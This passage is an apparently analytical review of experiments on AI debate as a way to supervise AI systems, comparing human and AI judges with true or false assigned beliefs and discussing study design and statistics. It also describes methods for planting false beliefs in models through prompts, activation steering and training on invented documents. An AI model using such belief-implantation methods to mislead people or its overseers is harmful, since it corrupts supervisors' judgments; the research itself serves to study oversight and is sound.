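Comparing an AI adviser with a list of information also helps to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) made this comparison after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the killing of Charlie Kirk. In both cases, conversations with an AI lowered belief in a cover-up by about 7 points relative to a control group. They lowered it more than the list did by 3.2 points for the Trump shooting, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 5.9 points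 for the Kirk shooting. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from the information alone.

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi et al., 2024) had people explore controversial issues using either a search system or a debate among several AI personas with different viewpoints. The debates reduced confirmation bias and people's conviction in their initial beliefs more than the search system did. Weaker conviction doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, though. It would help someone who was mistaken or overconfident, but it might leave someone who had good reasons for a correct view worse off.

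### Which judges a single adviser helps

A reliable adviser is most useful to people who know little about a question and are willing to trust it. These people also have the least protection when the adviser is wrong. Neither questioning it nor doing 20 minutes of research gave the participants in *Confirmation bias* much more protection. Knowledgeable people can improve on the adviser by overriding it, but only while their own confident answers are more reliable than the adviser's. That will be true of fewer of them as AI improves.

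People with confident false beliefs have the most to gain from a reliable adviser, but may not think they need one. The believers in the 2024 study shifted their views when an AI responded at length to their reasons, but the researchers had arranged that conversation. A supervisor who feels sure of a wrong answer may never start one.

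## AI judges instructed to hold a belief

Researchers have to work with the beliefs people already hold, but they can give an AI model a belief by writing it into the instructions. Experiments with such judges have produced the clearest evidence of amplification so far. When Carro and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief about a technology, debate raised its accuracy on specific questions from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they gave it the false belief instead, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

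People with false beliefs gained 24 points in the same study. Either AI judges respond to debate very differently from people, or an assigned belief isn't much like a real one. Good evidence supports the second explanation.

### Assigning a belief and checking it

Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs because the models already got most of the answers right. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right specific statement 85% of the time before any debate, which left few mistakes for debate to correct. The researchers put either the true or the false general statement in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They told the model to respond "authentically from this perspective", then had it judge the same debates with each belief.

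A persona is a fuller description of the person a model should imitate. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and other characteristics of people in their human study, along with their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. A persona may make a judge worse at reasoning as well as giving it different beliefs. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that a model scored 33% lower on reasoning tests, on average, when told to answer as a physically disabled person than when told to answer as an able-bodied one.

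Carro and colleagues also tried to change three small open models from the inside. At each layer of a language model, its internal state is a long list of numbers, the activations h. The researchers recorded these while a model answered questions as, for example, a physicist or somebody with a lifelong fear of flying. Subtracting the average activations of the ordinary assistant gave a direction v, scaled to length 1, that represents the persona. They then adjusted the activations in eight layers by the rule

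h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h point in the persona's direction v, and τ is a threshold. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the activations stay the same.

The researchers checked whether a belief had taken hold by measuring how often a judge's first specific answer matched its assigned general belief. With the system prompt, the match rate was 87%, compared with 67% for people's own beliefs. The 91% rate for true beliefs is weak evidence that the instructions worked, since the models would mostly have given those answers anyway. For false beliefs the rate was 83%, although the larger models chose the false statement only about 7% to 16% of the time without instructions.

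Changing the activations alone worked less well, raising the share of false answers from 26% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32% to 37% in Qwen2.5-7B. It had a much larger effect on Gemma-3-4B, but that model also became less accurate when steered toward the true belief, so the method seems to have damaged the model's knowledge. Combining all three methods produced a 79% match across the small models, little better than the 76% from the system prompt alone.

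### Personas on COVID-19 claims

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges given personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona, and 77.3% of the time when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that judges with personas could help to supervise advanced AI.

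They do not report the persona judges' accuracy separately for mainstream and skeptical personas, so the 78.5% can't show whether debate helped one group more. They do report how often AI judges reached the same verdict as the human judges on the same claims:

| Protocol and AI judge | Agreement with mainstream judges | Agreement with skeptical judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, no persona | 53.7% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
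| Consultancy, persona | 67.4% | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Debate, no persona | 65.5% | 70.4% | 67.9% |
| Debate, persona | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.1% |

Personas made the AI judges more like people in consultancy but not in debate. Rahman and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but two judges who are both usually right will agree more often than that even if their mistakes are unrelated. With accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1%, the expected agreement is

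0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 ≈ 61%

After debate, the persona judges agreed with people only about 5 points more often than calculated. By the same calculation, GPT-4o without a persona should have agreed with people 58% of the time, but it agreed 68% of the time. The personas seem to have made the judges more accurate without making their mistakes more like people's.

It isn't clear why imitating a person with ordinary opinions, some of them mistaken, would improve accuracy by 9 points. Other differences in the instructions may explain the gain. In consultancy, at least, the persona judges also received rules for checking whether each piece of evidence came with a source, and both kinds of judge were told to keep an objective tone. A model that follows such instructions may largely set its assigned opinions aside.

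### A flat average

Carro and colleagues report accuracy for each assigned belief. Averaged over grounded and erroneous judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 50.8% after debate and from 51.5% to 48.0% after consultancy. Neither change was significant, but these averages can hide effects within each group. This table shows the results for each group, with rates calculated from the paper's percentages.

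| Group and protocol | Accuracy before → after | Correction rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 181 (4%) |
| Erroneous, debate | 13.1% → 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Grounded, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 7 of 16 (44%) | 41 of 184 (22%) |
| Erroneous, consultancy | 11.0% → 21.0% | 36 of 178 (20%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |

Debate raised grounded judges' accuracy by 2 points and lowered erroneous judges' accuracy by 5. Consultancy lowered grounded judges' accuracy by 17 points and raised erroneous judges' accuracy by 10. Because the groups were the same size, most of these changes canceled out in the overall average.

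Starting accuracy explained the human judges' unequal gains, but it can't explain these results. The group that started lower fell further behind, and its correction rate was about a ninth of the other group's. Differences in skill or in the choice of claims can't explain the gap either, because the same model judged the same debates and only its assigned belief differed.

The changes for Claude were small enough to be chance when each group is taken separately (p = 0.50 for grounded judges and 0.13 for erroneous ones). They were larger when the researchers asked about a related claim after the debate. Grounded judges went from 88.9% to 96.5% and erroneous judges from 14.7% to 5.6%, with p-values just above 0.03 before correction for multiple tests. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because both its groups changed by more than 10 points in ordinary debates (p < 0.001 for each).

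| Model | Grounded accuracy | Erroneous accuracy | Grounded correction rate | Erroneous correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 26 of 27 | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 14 of 20 | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 2 of 2 | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 6 of 6 | 40 of 191 (21%) |

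Claude and GPT-5.2 polarized, since their erroneous judges were less accurate after debate than before. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate corrected all of the grounded judges' mistakes but only about a fifth of the erroneous judges' mistakes, and it overturned all seven of the erroneous judges' right answers. The erroneous judges still gained 17 points and the grounded judges only 3, which looks like the reverse of amplification, but the grounded judges had only 3 points left to gain.

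In all five models, debate was much more likely to correct a judge's wrong answer if the judge's assigned belief was true. Overall, it corrected 60 of 72 wrong answers from grounded judges (83%) and 113 of 877 from erroneous judges (13%).

Biased assimilation would predict the difference between Claude's results in debate and consultancy, because only debate always gives a judge with a false belief arguments for that belief.

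The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Carro and colleagues reminded the judge of its first answer and told it to take that answer into account in debate, but not in consultancy. This may have made erroneous judges less willing to correct their mistakes in debate. The reminder can't explain why they abandoned 23 of their 26 right answers, since it should have encouraged them to keep those too. The researchers also left out the reminder when they had Claude and other models evaluate debates before discussing them in groups. Grounded judges still gained 4 to 8 points, and erroneous judges still lost 2 to 13.

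### Small models and the order of arguments

In the small open models, a fault in the judge can look like an effect of its beliefs. When a system prompt assigned Gemma's beliefs, debate lowered accuracy from 77% to 62% for grounded judges and raised it from 11% to 18% for erroneous ones, as if debate had made each group less attached to its belief.

But Gemma mostly chose the answer whose argument came first. Its grounded judges rose to 95% when the argument for the right answer came first and fell to 29% when it came second. Its erroneous judges improved only when the argument for the right answer came first. Llama behaved similarly. Choosing answers by position moves any group toward 50%, as random guessing would.

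Qwen also favored the first argument, but the accuracy of its erroneous judges fell in both orders, from 45% to 22% when the right answer came first and to 5% when it came second. Order had no significant effect on Claude's judgments, so that preference doesn't explain its results.

### Role-play and belief

A judge instructed to hold a false belief may answer as if it held that belief while still representing it internally as false. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deeply a model had absorbed 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They checked whether the model applied a fact to related tasks and defended it when challenged, and whether its internal activations resembled those for facts it had learned in training.

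Facts supplied in a system prompt passed only the first test. A model might use the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, but it often abandoned the fact when a second model argued against it for four turns. The first model's activations for supplied facts also differed from those for facts it had learned. Training the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a fact as true worked much better, except for facts that contradicted basic science or history.

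*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found something similar in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always mentioned where the fact had come from. The researchers also translated the model's internal activations into words, and words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often than usual.

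Prompted beliefs collapse easily, but Carro and colleagues' erroneous judges kept theirs, probably because of their instructions. The researchers told judges to rely only on the assigned belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge, and said they "may" revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model with information about Concorde from its training was therefore supposed to ignore it unless a debater brought it up, and even then the model was allowed, but not required, to revise its belief. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how the models resolved the conflict.

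The debates may also have shown judges how to follow their instructions. For example, a judge told that reliable supersonic aircraft don't exist might at first answer, correctly, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. Then a debater points out that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. This shows which answer the assigned belief requires, and the judge switches to the wrong one. Every debater had to argue from the general statement behind its answer, so every debate offered this kind of guidance, which would also help grounded judges find the right answer.

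A person who sincerely held the false belief could reason the same way, but people did so much less often. Across all the human debates, erroneous judges abandoned 28% of their initially right answers, compared with 81% (91 of 113) for erroneous AI judges.

The models' own mistakes provide a better comparison. Without an assigned belief, the same five models gave 115 wrong answers before the debates, and debate corrected 42 of them (37%). That is close to the 35% for human judges in ordinary debates, and nearly three times the 13% for AI judges with an assigned false belief. The rate ranged from 18% for Claude to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models' own mistakes may have been on different questions from the assigned ones. Even so, debate seems considerably more likely to correct a mistake a model made itself than one it was told to make.

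### What simulated judges can replace

Simulated judges poorly predict how many mistaken human supervisors a debate would correct. Debate changed the accuracy of erroneous AI judges by between −11 and +17 points, depending on the model, so testing only one model could easily have given the wrong direction. After debate, the gap between grounded and erroneous judges was 85 points for Claude and 26 for people.

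People's most confident answers were more often right. Among Claude judges and others that evaluated debates before group discussion, however, confidence depended mainly on whether an answer fitted the assigned belief. Fitting the belief added 10 points of confidence, while being right added 3.5. AI judges assigned a false belief were therefore less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and keeping only their most confident verdicts would have made the results worse.

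*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political experiments with models that had no persona and found that the models did not show the motivated reasoning seen in people. Models without an assigned belief may judge claims reasonably well, but they can't show how a committed skeptic would respond.

Simulated judges are more useful for finding faults before a study with people begins. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI and 507 from people. They could also present each debate in both orders and to AI judges with either belief. The results also apply directly to AI supervisors whose instructions contain a false statement. If a company gave GPT-5.2 a mistaken policy document and told it to judge from that perspective, debate might make its verdicts less accurate.

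Researchers could study how debate affects beliefs a model actually holds by using questions it gets wrong without being told to, or by training it to hold a false belief. Sutradhar and Roger developed a way to do the latter without training a separate model for each belief. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in the prompt each time. When the prompt contained a new false fact, the trained model treated it as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training, and its activations no longer indicated that the fact was false. However, it still abandoned the false fact under repeated challenge more often than models trained on one fact at a time. This would matter in a debate, where the judge's belief may be challenged repeatedly.

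## How to test whether the benefit is unequal

In the human study on COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among judges who agreed with the scientific consensus. In the one on unfamiliar technologies, debate raised accuracy more among judges with false general beliefs. The two results are compatible, though they seem to disagree, and neither study had enough judgments to show that the difference between its groups was more than chance.

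A protocol's benefit is unequal if its effect differs between two groups of judges, and the size of that difference is called the interaction. If debate beats consultancy by 15 points in one group and by 5 in another, the interaction is 10 points. Its margin of error is larger than the margin for either group alone.

### One significant result and one that is not

In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and by 4.7 points among skeptical judges (p = 0.2). These p-values don't show that debate works better for mainstream judges, because each comes from comparing one group's result with zero, not with the other group's result. The statisticians Gelman and Stern make this point in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

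*Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) gives an example with a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence, and one of 0.2, which looks like none. They correspond to effects 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The effects differ by 1.5 standard errors, but because both contain chance error, the standard error of their difference is √2, or about 1.4, times that of each effect. Two runs of the same experiment could therefore easily produce this pair.

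The debates on unfamiliar technologies produced almost the same pair of p-values. Before correction for multiple tests, they were 0.007 for erroneous judges and 0.29 for grounded ones. The gains were 24.4 and 8.5 points, a difference of 15.9 with a standard error of 9.8. If the true gains were equal, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, describes the mistake in an experiment with two groups and two conditions, the same layout as both human studies. The mistake is common elsewhere too. *When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, mentions a well-known study that linked men's homosexuality to having older brothers but not older sisters, because only the number of brothers had a significant effect.

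For the COVID-19 study, the right comparison is

interaction = (71.1 − 55.9) − (69.0 − 64.3) = 10.5 points

An accuracy p measured over n sessions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the sessions were independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the four accuracies' variances, or about 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −2 to 23 points, and the p-value is about 0.10.

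Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test using odds. They estimated that the effect of debate, compared with consultancy, on the odds of a right answer was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for skeptical ones (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). The raw counts give a similar ratio of about 1.57, because debate multiplied the odds by 1.94 for mainstream judges and by 1.24 for skeptical judges.

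So the study offers weak evidence that debate's advantage was larger for mainstream judges, and also only weak evidence that debate alone helped both groups equally. The two groups gained 6.9 and 7.0 points, but the difference between those gains has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. To show that two gains are equal, researchers should name the largest difference they would consider unimportant and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that difference of zero. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,600 debates, compared with the 448 in the study.

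### How many judgments a test needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. To detect a 10-point interaction, the standard error must therefore be no more than about 3.6 points. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the COVID-19 study would have needed

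896 × (6.3/3.57)² ≈ 2,800 independent sessions

With 896, it had about a 35% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. It could reliably detect only interactions of about 18 points or more.

An average effect is much easier to detect than an interaction. About 700 sessions would be enough to detect a 10-point advantage for debate, averaged across all judges. An interaction compares four smaller groups, which doubles the standard error, so detecting one of the same size takes four times as many sessions. If the interaction is only half as large as the average effect, which seems plausible for most protocols, it takes 16 times as many.

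Carro and colleagues chose their sample size to test for an interaction, but they report interaction tests only for panels of AI judges, not for people. In a power analysis covering five protocols and two belief groups, they calculated that they needed at least 200 people.

The researchers planned a small sample because they assumed a "medium" effect, a standard category in power analysis (f = 0.25). When two protocols are compared on answers scored right or wrong, a medium effect means an interaction of about 50 percentage points, as when debate beats consultancy by 50 points in one group and by nothing in the other. With 172 judges in ordinary debate and consultancy, the study could reliably detect an interaction of at least about 42 points. Detecting one of 10 points would take about 3,000 judges.

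### Many judgments from the same people

Those figures assume that every judgment is independent. That assumption is reasonable for the study of unfamiliar technologies, where each person took part once, but in the COVID-19 study 68 people produced all 896 sessions. A judge who readily agrees with consultants will probably do so repeatedly, so ten sessions with that judge contain less information than one session with each of ten judges.

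Rahman and colleagues' statistical model partly allows for this. It gives each judge a personal level of accuracy, but assumes that debate shifts every judge in a belief group by the same amount on the log-odds scale. In reality, debate may help some judges much more than others. Suppose debate's advantage varies between judges with a standard deviation of 15 points. With about 25 judges in each group, the standard error of the interaction could never fall below

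15 × √(1/25 + 1/26) ≈ 4.2 points

however many claims each person judged. This is already more than the 3.6 points needed to detect a 10-point interaction, so the researchers would have needed more judges rather than more sessions.

The study used 121 claims and often had several people judge the same one, but the model also has no term for claims. Some claims are easier to defend than others, and an opponent may matter most when the misleading evidence is persuasive. Without that term, we can't tell from the model whether the result would hold for a new set of COVID-19 claims.

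### Judges who guess again

Regression toward the mean can make a benefit look unequal, because people who guessed the first time may guess differently the second time.

Suppose that 30% of judges ignore the debate and pick an answer at random. Groups that start at 20% and 61.7%, as the erroneous and grounded judges did, would end at

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%

0.7 × 61.7% + 0.3 × 50% = 58.2%

The erroneous group gains 9 points and the grounded group loses 3.5, though nobody has learned anything. The actual difference between the groups was 15.9 points, so guessing could explain most of it (12.5 points), but not why both groups improved.

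The harm rate suggests that fewer than 30% were guessing. Random guesses turn right answers into wrong ones half the time, so 30% guessing would cause a harm rate of at least 15%. The rate in the ordinary debates was 11% (4 of 38), which is consistent with at most about 21% guessing, though 30% remains possible with so few people. Erroneous judges also wouldn't guess entirely at random, since their usual accuracy before any arguments was only about 30%. If 30% of them answered again at that rate, the group's accuracy would rise only from 20% to 23%.

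A retest group would replace these assumptions with a measurement. Its members would answer a question, spend as long on an unrelated task as other judges spend on the debate, and answer again. If erroneous judges in the retest group rose from 20% to 29%, debate would account for about 15 of the 24 points that erroneous judges gained under it, and if they stayed at 20%, it would account for all 24. Researchers could also subtract the retest group's correction and harm rates from those under debate.

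Neither human study had such a group. Consultancy can't take its place, because consultants change people's minds in both directions. Comparing a protocol with consultancy can still cancel out regression, because regression moves two groups by the same amount if they start at the same accuracy and guess equally often. Regression is therefore a much smaller concern in the COVID-19 study, where mainstream and skeptical judges started only about 2 points apart in the debates and 30% guessing would have lowered both groups by about 4 points.

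Researchers who want to group judges by their first answer to the specific question can ask it twice before the protocol. They can use the first answer to assign groups and the second to measure starting accuracy. Most of the change caused by lucky and unlucky first guesses will then occur before the debate begins.

### Final accuracy or change in accuracy

Researchers can compare debate with consultancy by judges' final judgments or by how much those judgments changed. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, the group that seems to benefit more depends on which measure is used.

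| Measure of debate's advantage over consultancy | Grounded judges | Erroneous judges | Difference (erroneous minus grounded) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 10.6 points | 27.6 points | +17.0 | 17.7 |
| Final accuracy | 11.9 points | 10.1 points | −1.8 | 14.8 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the start | 11.5 points | 15.5 points | +4.0 | 14.5 |

Debate's advantage was more than twice as large for erroneous judges when measured by change in accuracy, but slightly smaller when measured by final accuracy. The results differ because the erroneous judges in the debates started with 20.0% right, while those in the consultancies started with 37.5%. Measuring change counts this entire 17.5-point gap toward debate's advantage, while measuring final accuracy counts none of it.

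Baseline adjustment is a compromise that uses the data to decide how much credit to give:

adjusted advantage = difference in final accuracy − b × difference in starting accuracy

Here b measures how much of a head start lasts until the end. Setting b to 1 gives the change score, and setting it to 0 gives final accuracy. In this study, judges who started with the right answer were about 31 percentage points more likely to finish with it than judges in the same group and protocol who started with the wrong one, so b is about 0.31. For erroneous judges the calculation is

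10.1 − 0.31 × (20.0 − 37.5) ≈ 15.5 points

Higher starting accuracy carried over more in debate, where b was about 0.5, than in consultancy, where b was about 0.1 because so many people switched. Allowing b to differ and giving both protocols the same starting accuracy produces much the same result, with advantages of 11.4 points for grounded judges and 14.3 points for erroneous ones.

The adjusted figures are the best of the three, but their difference of 4 points is much smaller than the standard error of 14.5. The adjustment also works best if people were assigned to protocols at random. Carro and colleagues describe assigning claims at random but don't say the same of protocols, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for ordinary debate. If the two protocols attracted different sorts of people, adjusting for one first answer would account for only part of that difference.

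The choice between measuring final accuracy and measuring change in accuracy matters less in the COVID-19 study. Debate's advantage was larger for mainstream judges by 10.5 points in final accuracy (standard error 6.3) and by 12.4 points in change in accuracy (standard error 7.4).

In both studies, debate's advantage in final accuracy was larger for judges with the more accurate general views, by 10.5 points in one study and 1.8 in the other. For change in accuracy, the two studies' results point in opposite directions, and their interactions differ by 29 points. But the standard error of that difference is about 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance. There is no need to explain why COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft produce opposite patterns until larger studies confirm that they do.

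### Percentage points, odds and ceilings

Whether a protocol helps evaluators with mistaken prior beliefs more than others can depend on the scale used. Suppose it raises accuracy from 50% to 70% among evaluators with mistaken beliefs and from 80% to 92% among the rest. The first group gains more percentage points, 20 against 12. But the odds of a right answer are multiplied by 2.3 for the first group and 2.9 for the second, and the protocol removes 40% of the first group's mistakes and 60% of the second's.

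Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many training labels will be wrong. Odds, the scale of Bayes' rule, are better for measuring how strongly the arguments moved people. Researchers should choose their main scale in advance and report results on both.

Some interactions don't depend on the scale. Under consultancy, skeptical judges finished ahead of mainstream ones, while under debate they finished 2 points behind. If that reversal is real, stretching or compressing the scale can't remove it. However, a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

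Ceiling effects cause a related problem. A group that starts at 97% accuracy, as one set of AI judges did, can gain at most three points, so even a perfect protocol will seem to help it less than a group that starts at 50%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a milder ceiling effect may partly explain their results with human judges, and they advise readers to treat the pattern as descriptive. The best remedy is to pilot the claims and drop those that either group nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

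### Good judgment or a lucky leaning

Judges' accuracy depends on both how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and which way they lean when they can't. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures the two separately.

In consultancy, for example, let H be the share of right consultants a group ends up agreeing with, and F the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

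discrimination (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

leaning toward agreement = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

A group that agreed with right and wrong consultants equally often would have a d′ of 0, whatever its overall rate of agreement. This table applies the formulas to the COVID-19 consultancies.

| Judges | Agreed with right consultants | Agreed with wrong consultants | Discrimination | Leaning toward agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
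| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Skeptical | 82% | 53% | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Skeptical judges were better at telling right consultants from wrong ones and were also less inclined to agree with consultants overall. If the sessions were independent, the difference in how often judges agreed is fairly unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but the difference in how well they told right from wrong could easily be (p ≈ 0.25).

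But the accuracy gap depends more on discrimination than on leaning. If equal numbers of consultants were right and wrong, the skeptical judges would lead by about 7 points. Giving mainstream judges the skeptics' leaning without changing their discrimination would close only about 2 of those points. The difference in discrimination is also less certain than the difference in leaning, so a replication might find a much smaller gap.

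For the unfamiliar technologies, where every true specific statement fits the true general belief, nobody can make this separation within one belief group. A grounded judge who merely followed that belief would score 100%, and an erroneous judge who did the same would score 0%, even if neither could evaluate an argument. Comparing the groups allows a rough separation. Let G and E be the accuracy of grounded and erroneous judges. Then

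truth tracking = ½[z(G) + z(E)]

pull of the general belief = ½[z(G) − z(E)]

| Judges and protocol | Truth tracking, before → after | Pull of the belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | −0.27 → 0.20 | 0.57 → 0.34 |
| People, consultancy | −0.03 → −0.10 | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 0.12 → 0.05 | 1.24 → 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 0.09 → −0.07 | 1.32 → 0.74 |

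Debate made people better at tracking the truth. It also seems to have weakened the influence of their general beliefs, though that change could be chance. For Claude, debate strengthened the influence of the assigned belief and barely affected truth tracking. Consultancy nearly halved that influence without improving Claude's truth tracking, so the erroneous judges' 10-point gain in consultancy came from the assigned belief influencing them less.

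For people, the "pull" includes some real knowledge, because a person who knows that supersonic aircraft exist may also know something about American policy toward them. Claims like the one about cloth masks, where the true answer seems to go against a true general belief, would help distinguish knowledge from leaning.

### Beliefs that nobody assigned

Researchers can randomly assign people to debate or consultancy, but they can't randomly assign prior beliefs. Mainstream and skeptical judges may also differ in their politics, education, trust in AI and patience with long arguments. Even a large and certain interaction would show only that debate's benefit differed between the two groups, not that their beliefs about COVID-19 caused the difference.

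Statistical controls can adjust only for characteristics that researchers measure. Rahman and colleagues controlled for experience with AI in all their models. They also controlled for politics in the consultancy model and for whether judges lived in an urban, suburban or rural area in the debate model, partly because a stepwise procedure had selected those variables. Because the controls differ, comparing the odds ratios of 0.70 and 1.10 for mainstream judges under the two protocols doesn't isolate the interaction. The figure of 1.55 from their combined model is a better estimate.

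For unfamiliar topics, a stronger solution is to have each person judge debates on several topics, because the same person is usually right about some and wrong about others. Somebody may know that exoplanets exist but doubt that quantum computers do. If that person judges debates on both, researchers can compare the benefits while intelligence, patience and trust in AI stay the same. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, each person judged only one topic, but its ten topics would suit this design well.

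Researchers could also create the prior beliefs. They might give randomly chosen participants a misleading article about an obscure technology, run the debate, and correct the article afterward. This would separate the effect of the belief from other differences between people, though a new belief may be easier to give up than one held for years.

### A design that would answer the question

A good study would first ask each participant about all the general topics, then select some that the participant is right about and some that they are wrong about. Within each topic, the true answer should fit the true general belief for half of the specific questions and the false one for the other half. Participants would answer each specific question, be randomly assigned to read a debate, question a consultant or do an unrelated task, and then answer again. They should have the same opportunity to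 ask questions in debate and consultancy, so that the opponent is the only difference.

Researchers should keep everyone they assign to a protocol in the analysis. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, partly because they excluded people who failed an attention check given after the debate or consultancy. If one protocol is harder to follow, such a check removes more people from that group, and the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Giving the attention check before the protocol avoids this problem.

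To compare debate with either of the other conditions, the researchers could fit the model

logit P(right) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂E + β₃DE + β₄X + (u₀ + u₁D + u₂E) + (v₀ + v₁D)

The left side is the log-odds that the final answer is right. D is 1 for debate and 0 for the comparison condition, E is 1 if the judge's general belief about the topic is false, and X is 1 if the judge's first specific answer was right. The u terms let judges differ in accuracy, in how much debate helps them and how much a false belief hurts them. The v terms let claims differ in difficulty and in how much debate helps.

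The coefficient β₃ measures the interaction between protocol and belief. A positive value means that debate helps more when the judge's general belief is false, and a negative value means amplification. Because β₃ is on the log-odds scale, researchers should also use the model to predict accuracy for each of the four combinations of protocol and belief, and report the interaction in percentage points with its confidence interval.

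Two additions to the model would show where an interaction comes from. The first is the product DX, which tests whether debate affects initially right and initially wrong answers differently. With DX included, β₃ compares judges who gave the same first answer, so it measures whether debate corrects a given mistake as often in both groups, even if one group has more mistakes to correct. The second is a variable for whether the true answer fits the judge's general belief, along with its product with D. The variable measures how strongly the belief influences judges' answers, and the product tests whether debate weakens that influence.

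Detecting a 10-point interaction with 80% power takes about 2,800 independent judgments for each pair of conditions, so three conditions need about 4,200. A study meant to detect only interactions of 20 points or more needs a quarter as many. Repeated judgments by the same person would raise these numbers, while comparing each person's true and false beliefs would lower them, so a pilot study should estimate the variation first.

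This test wouldn't be especially expensive. Rahman and colleagues paid about $16 an hour for their screening survey, and their sessions took 11 minutes. At that rate, 4,200 sessions would cost around $12,000 in pay. Finding people with strong and consistent views costs more, since screening 650 people yielded a shortlist of 158. Unfamiliar topics need much less screening, because roughly half of the people who answer already hold the false belief.

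## Panels of judges with different beliefs

Other judges can outvote a judge who holds a false belief, but whether this works depends on how often the judges are right after the debate. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, erroneous judges were still wrong more often than right, so a panel of them should do worse than one alone, whereas a panel of grounded judges should do better. Voting can therefore widen the accuracy gap between the two groups after debate has narrowed it.

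### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the size of a jury affects a majority vote between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others. A panel of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

P₃ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If p is above 1/2, the majority's probability of being right is larger than p and approaches 1 as the panel grows. If p is below 1/2, that probability is smaller than p, and larger panels are more likely to be wrong. The table applies the theorem to the accuracy of human judges after an ordinary debate.

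| Judges on the panel | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grounded | 70.2% | 78.7% | 87.7% |
| All erroneous | 44.4% | 41.7% | 38.0% |
| Gap | 25.8 points | 37.0 points | 49.7 points |

With seven judges the gap is wider than the 42 points that separated individual judges before they read anything.

A panel of two erroneous judges and one grounded judge would be right 54.4% of the time, 13 points more than a panel of three erroneous judges. Two grounded judges and one erroneous judge would be right 67.9% of the time, 11 points less than three grounded judges. Mixing judges therefore hardly changes average accuracy, but neither mixed panel would do worse than a coin toss.

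Voting would have produced a smaller accuracy gap between mainstream and skeptical judges in the COVID-19 study. The two groups were about equally accurate after debate, so a panel of three mainstream judges would reach about 80% accuracy and a panel of three skeptical judges about 77%.

These figures assume that judges make mistakes independently, which is probably untrue of people who have read the same debate. If judges were right 90% of the time on half the claims and 50% of the time on the other half, they would average 70%. Panels of three would then reach only 74%, rather than the 78% the formula gives for p = 0.7, and adding judges would not improve accuracy on the harder half.

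### Votes counted after the fact

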